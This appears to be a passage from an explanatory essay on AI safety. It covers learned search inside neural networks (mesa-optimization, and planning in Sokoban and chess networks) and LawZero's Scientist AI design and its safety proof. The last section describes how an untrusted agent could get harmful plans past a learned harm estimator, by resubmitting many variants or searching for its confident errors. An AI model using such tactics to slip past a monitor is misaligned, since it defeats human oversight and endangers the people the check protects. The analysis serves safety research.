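If the single pass is strong and the loop adds little quality, the network might be running its own search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Learned optimization, which the paper calls mesa-optimization, occurs when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer.

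A system can produce good results without meeting this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. The corrected contribution is only a comparison of outputs, so even a perfectly accurate measurement of it can't establish that a network is an optimizer.

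A strong single pass can have other explanations. The network may have learned heuristics, rules that usually work without comparing alternatives. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. The network may also have stored a mapping from familiar questions to answers. The Tiny Recursive Model, whose accuracy fell to zero without its puzzle identifiers, may rely partly on such a mapping. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that for many networks, most of the optimization happened during training and left them with highly tuned heuristics.

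They also give a simple model of when learned search should appear. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different strategy. It can use $f(x)$ of those bits to build a network that does $x$ bits of searching in whatever situation it meets, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x=5$, and nearly all of the roughly 1,000 bits per situation come from training. With 100 situations, the network's own search supplies 50 bits and training 75. With 200, search supplies all 100.

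The model is crude, as its inventors say, but it suggests that varied tasks favor learned search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned search to be more likely in networks that can save and recall information, and less likely under a penalty on running time. These predictions are useful for choosing which networks to examine, but confirming that a particular network searches still requires evidence from inside it.

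### Planning inside Sokoban and chess networks

The most detailed evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a recurrent network called DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times before each move. It learned from rewards for solving levels and had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

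Some of the early evidence was behavioral. Showing the network the first position ten times, which gives it extra time to compute before it moves, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network also gets this extra time on its own by pacing in cycles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this. They identified an internal representation of a plan that affects the network's behavior and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

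In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used simple classifiers trained on the network's internal states to decode its plans square by square. The network seemed to connect boxes to targets first, then add its own movements where necessary. Bush and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive of an internal search.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds these plans. The network has 96 internal channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and 59 of them store planned paths. A high number in a "right" channel for boxes means a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the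 last few steps, so another route can form. If two routes for the same box conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box and agent movements changed the network's next action in 88% of attempts. Strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other independently trained networks.

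Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Their evidence for search is strong, but the network's objective is harder to identify. The path channels act somewhat like estimates of each move's value, but they don't account for path length, even though every step reduces the network's reward. The network generally takes shorter routes only because those tend to connect to the target first. Its choice of route therefore depends partly on how the search runs rather than on an explicitly represented objective, so the network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer only loosely.

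The 4.7% gain from extra computation could not have established any of this, because it could equally have come from a repeated calculation that improves the next move without building a plan. The network already had something like a score for candidate paths, but researchers could not record it until they found the channels that hold it.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that Leela Chess Zero's policy network internally represents good future moves and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. Tree search still added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues. So a large gain from a visible loop doesn't show that the network never looks ahead on its own.

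The evidence is less clear for language models. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

### Scientist AI

Some designers want to confine search to a procedure that people can inspect. LawZero, a research organization whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design of this kind called Scientist AI. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes two kinds of agency. With explicit agency, engineers wrap a system in a visible loop that keeps it acting until the task is done. With implicit agency, training gives the network drives that nobody specified.

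The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior. Computing this exactly would require assigning a prior probability to every possible theory of the world, updating those probabilities on the data, and using them to weight an average of the theories' predictions. This is intractable, so a network has to approximate the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the proposal, calls such a network an "inference machine".

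Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. First, a statement in the data such as "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular source said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Second, the training signal can't depend on what a prediction causes once someone uses it, a property called consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game.

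The Predictor in *The Scientist AI* only estimates probabilities, so a generator proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for it to evaluate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor judges them impartially.

A program called the Scaffold decides what to ask and what to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the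 Scaffold returns no prediction.

The Scaffold can also choose between outcomes. A price forecast may move the market, so several forecasts might each come true if released. The Scaffold may then pick the one with the lowest predicted harm. This optimizes over real-world outcomes, but the criterion is in code that people can read and audit.

When search is visible, people can record every candidate and its score, rerun the procedure with a step removed, and change the objective without retraining the network. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded search may also reduce the network's need to learn its own. But the network might still learn to search. MuZero played well with its search switched off, and its scores don't show whether its network had learned to search or just to recognize good moves.

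### What the 2026 safety argument assumes

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the harm check in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They group possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

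$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any band were dangerous, and training made them at most 1,000 times as common, the risk would be no more than one in a million.

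The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety argument depends mostly on its assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band before training, and training doesn't make them much more common within a band.
- The training signal doesn't depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers.
- The prior and the data are neutral, so the target itself doesn't steer toward harm.
- A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe over a whole deployment with the harm check in place.
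- The Scaffold chooses what to release by explicit, audited criteria.

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would be rare because it would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for harm, with 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors are independent, only one Predictor in $10^{20000}$ makes all 10,000 errors. They call the numbers illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

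Still, the argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small requires the errors to be mostly separate. One flaw in a Predictor, such as underrating slow, cumulative harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a more technical version of this problem, in which their estimate of rarity can collapse if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. The search could refute the assumption by finding many, but it could not prove it.

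None of this depends on a loop's measured share of performance. The generator, here called the Explainer, proposes sets of statements, and the Predictor can either answer directly or average its estimates over those sets. The argument applies in the same way to both kinds of answer, so the inequality would be the same whether the Explainer improved accuracy by 2 points or by 30.

The argument also allows that the network may contain search. Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimizer hidden in the weights remains a concern, but they argue that it could do serious harm only if it showed up in the explanations or produced the same rare pattern of coordinated errors.

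The measured share matters more for the claim that people can inspect the system's reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues expect predictions to pass through an explicit causal model, which should make hidden goals easier to discover. If the direct answers nearly matched the averaged ones, an auditor who read the explanations might be inspecting something that has little influence on the result. One could test this by replacing the proposed statements with irrelevant ones and checking whether the probability changes. Switching the Explainer off and comparing accuracy would be less informative, because the Predictor learns from the Explainer's proposals during training, and its direct answers may already reflect them.

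### Visible loops that exploit a learned estimator

People can watch a loop closely and still miss that it is exploiting its score. Every approved plan in the search log would have a low estimated harm, whether or not the estimates were right. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent. An agent that can submit 100 different versions of a harmful plan then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

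Fornasiere and colleagues support the separation of generator and estimator with results from the theory of proof systems, where a limited verifier can benefit from the advice of an untrusted prover. Those verifiers follow exact rules, and their guarantees hold against any prover. A learned estimator has no such guarantee, and a persistent generator is likely to find its systematic errors.

To make the estimator cautious, Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. This helps where the Predictor is unsure, but a search for low predicted harm will tend to find cases where it is confidently wrong. They prove that confident errors become rare with enough training, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries the deployed system makes. If the Scaffold runs a search, those queries include whatever the search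 turns up, so the assumption is much harder to satisfy. For example, if the Predictor confidently underestimates the harm of one candidate in 10,000, a pool of 1,000 has nearly a 10% chance of containing such a candidate, and a rule that picks the lowest predicted harm would probably choose it.

Another reply is that some visible loops don't select the highest-scoring candidate. When the Predictor averages over the Explainer's proposals, for example, that step avoids the optimizer's curse. The curse would return if the Scaffold kept only the explanation that made an action look safest.

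Consequence invariance helps in a different way. Within a training run, the Predictor gets no feedback from its own deployed answers, so exploits that a loop discovers in use can't enter the single pass that way. A later run may include records of what happened, but only as ordinary observations. Consequence invariance doesn't stop a loop from exploiting existing errors.

The 2026 safety argument leaves much of this problem open because it covers harm that originates in the Predictor and excludes adversarial queries and agents built on top of the Predictor. That is a reasonable scope for a first proof, but it leaves out one of the main uses LawZero has in mind, checking the actions of AI agents that people don't fully trust. In that use, the Predictor's harm estimate is the proxy. A test of the combined system would have to count the harmful plans it approved, using a check that neither the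 agent nor the Scaffold had optimized against, such as simulation or expert review.
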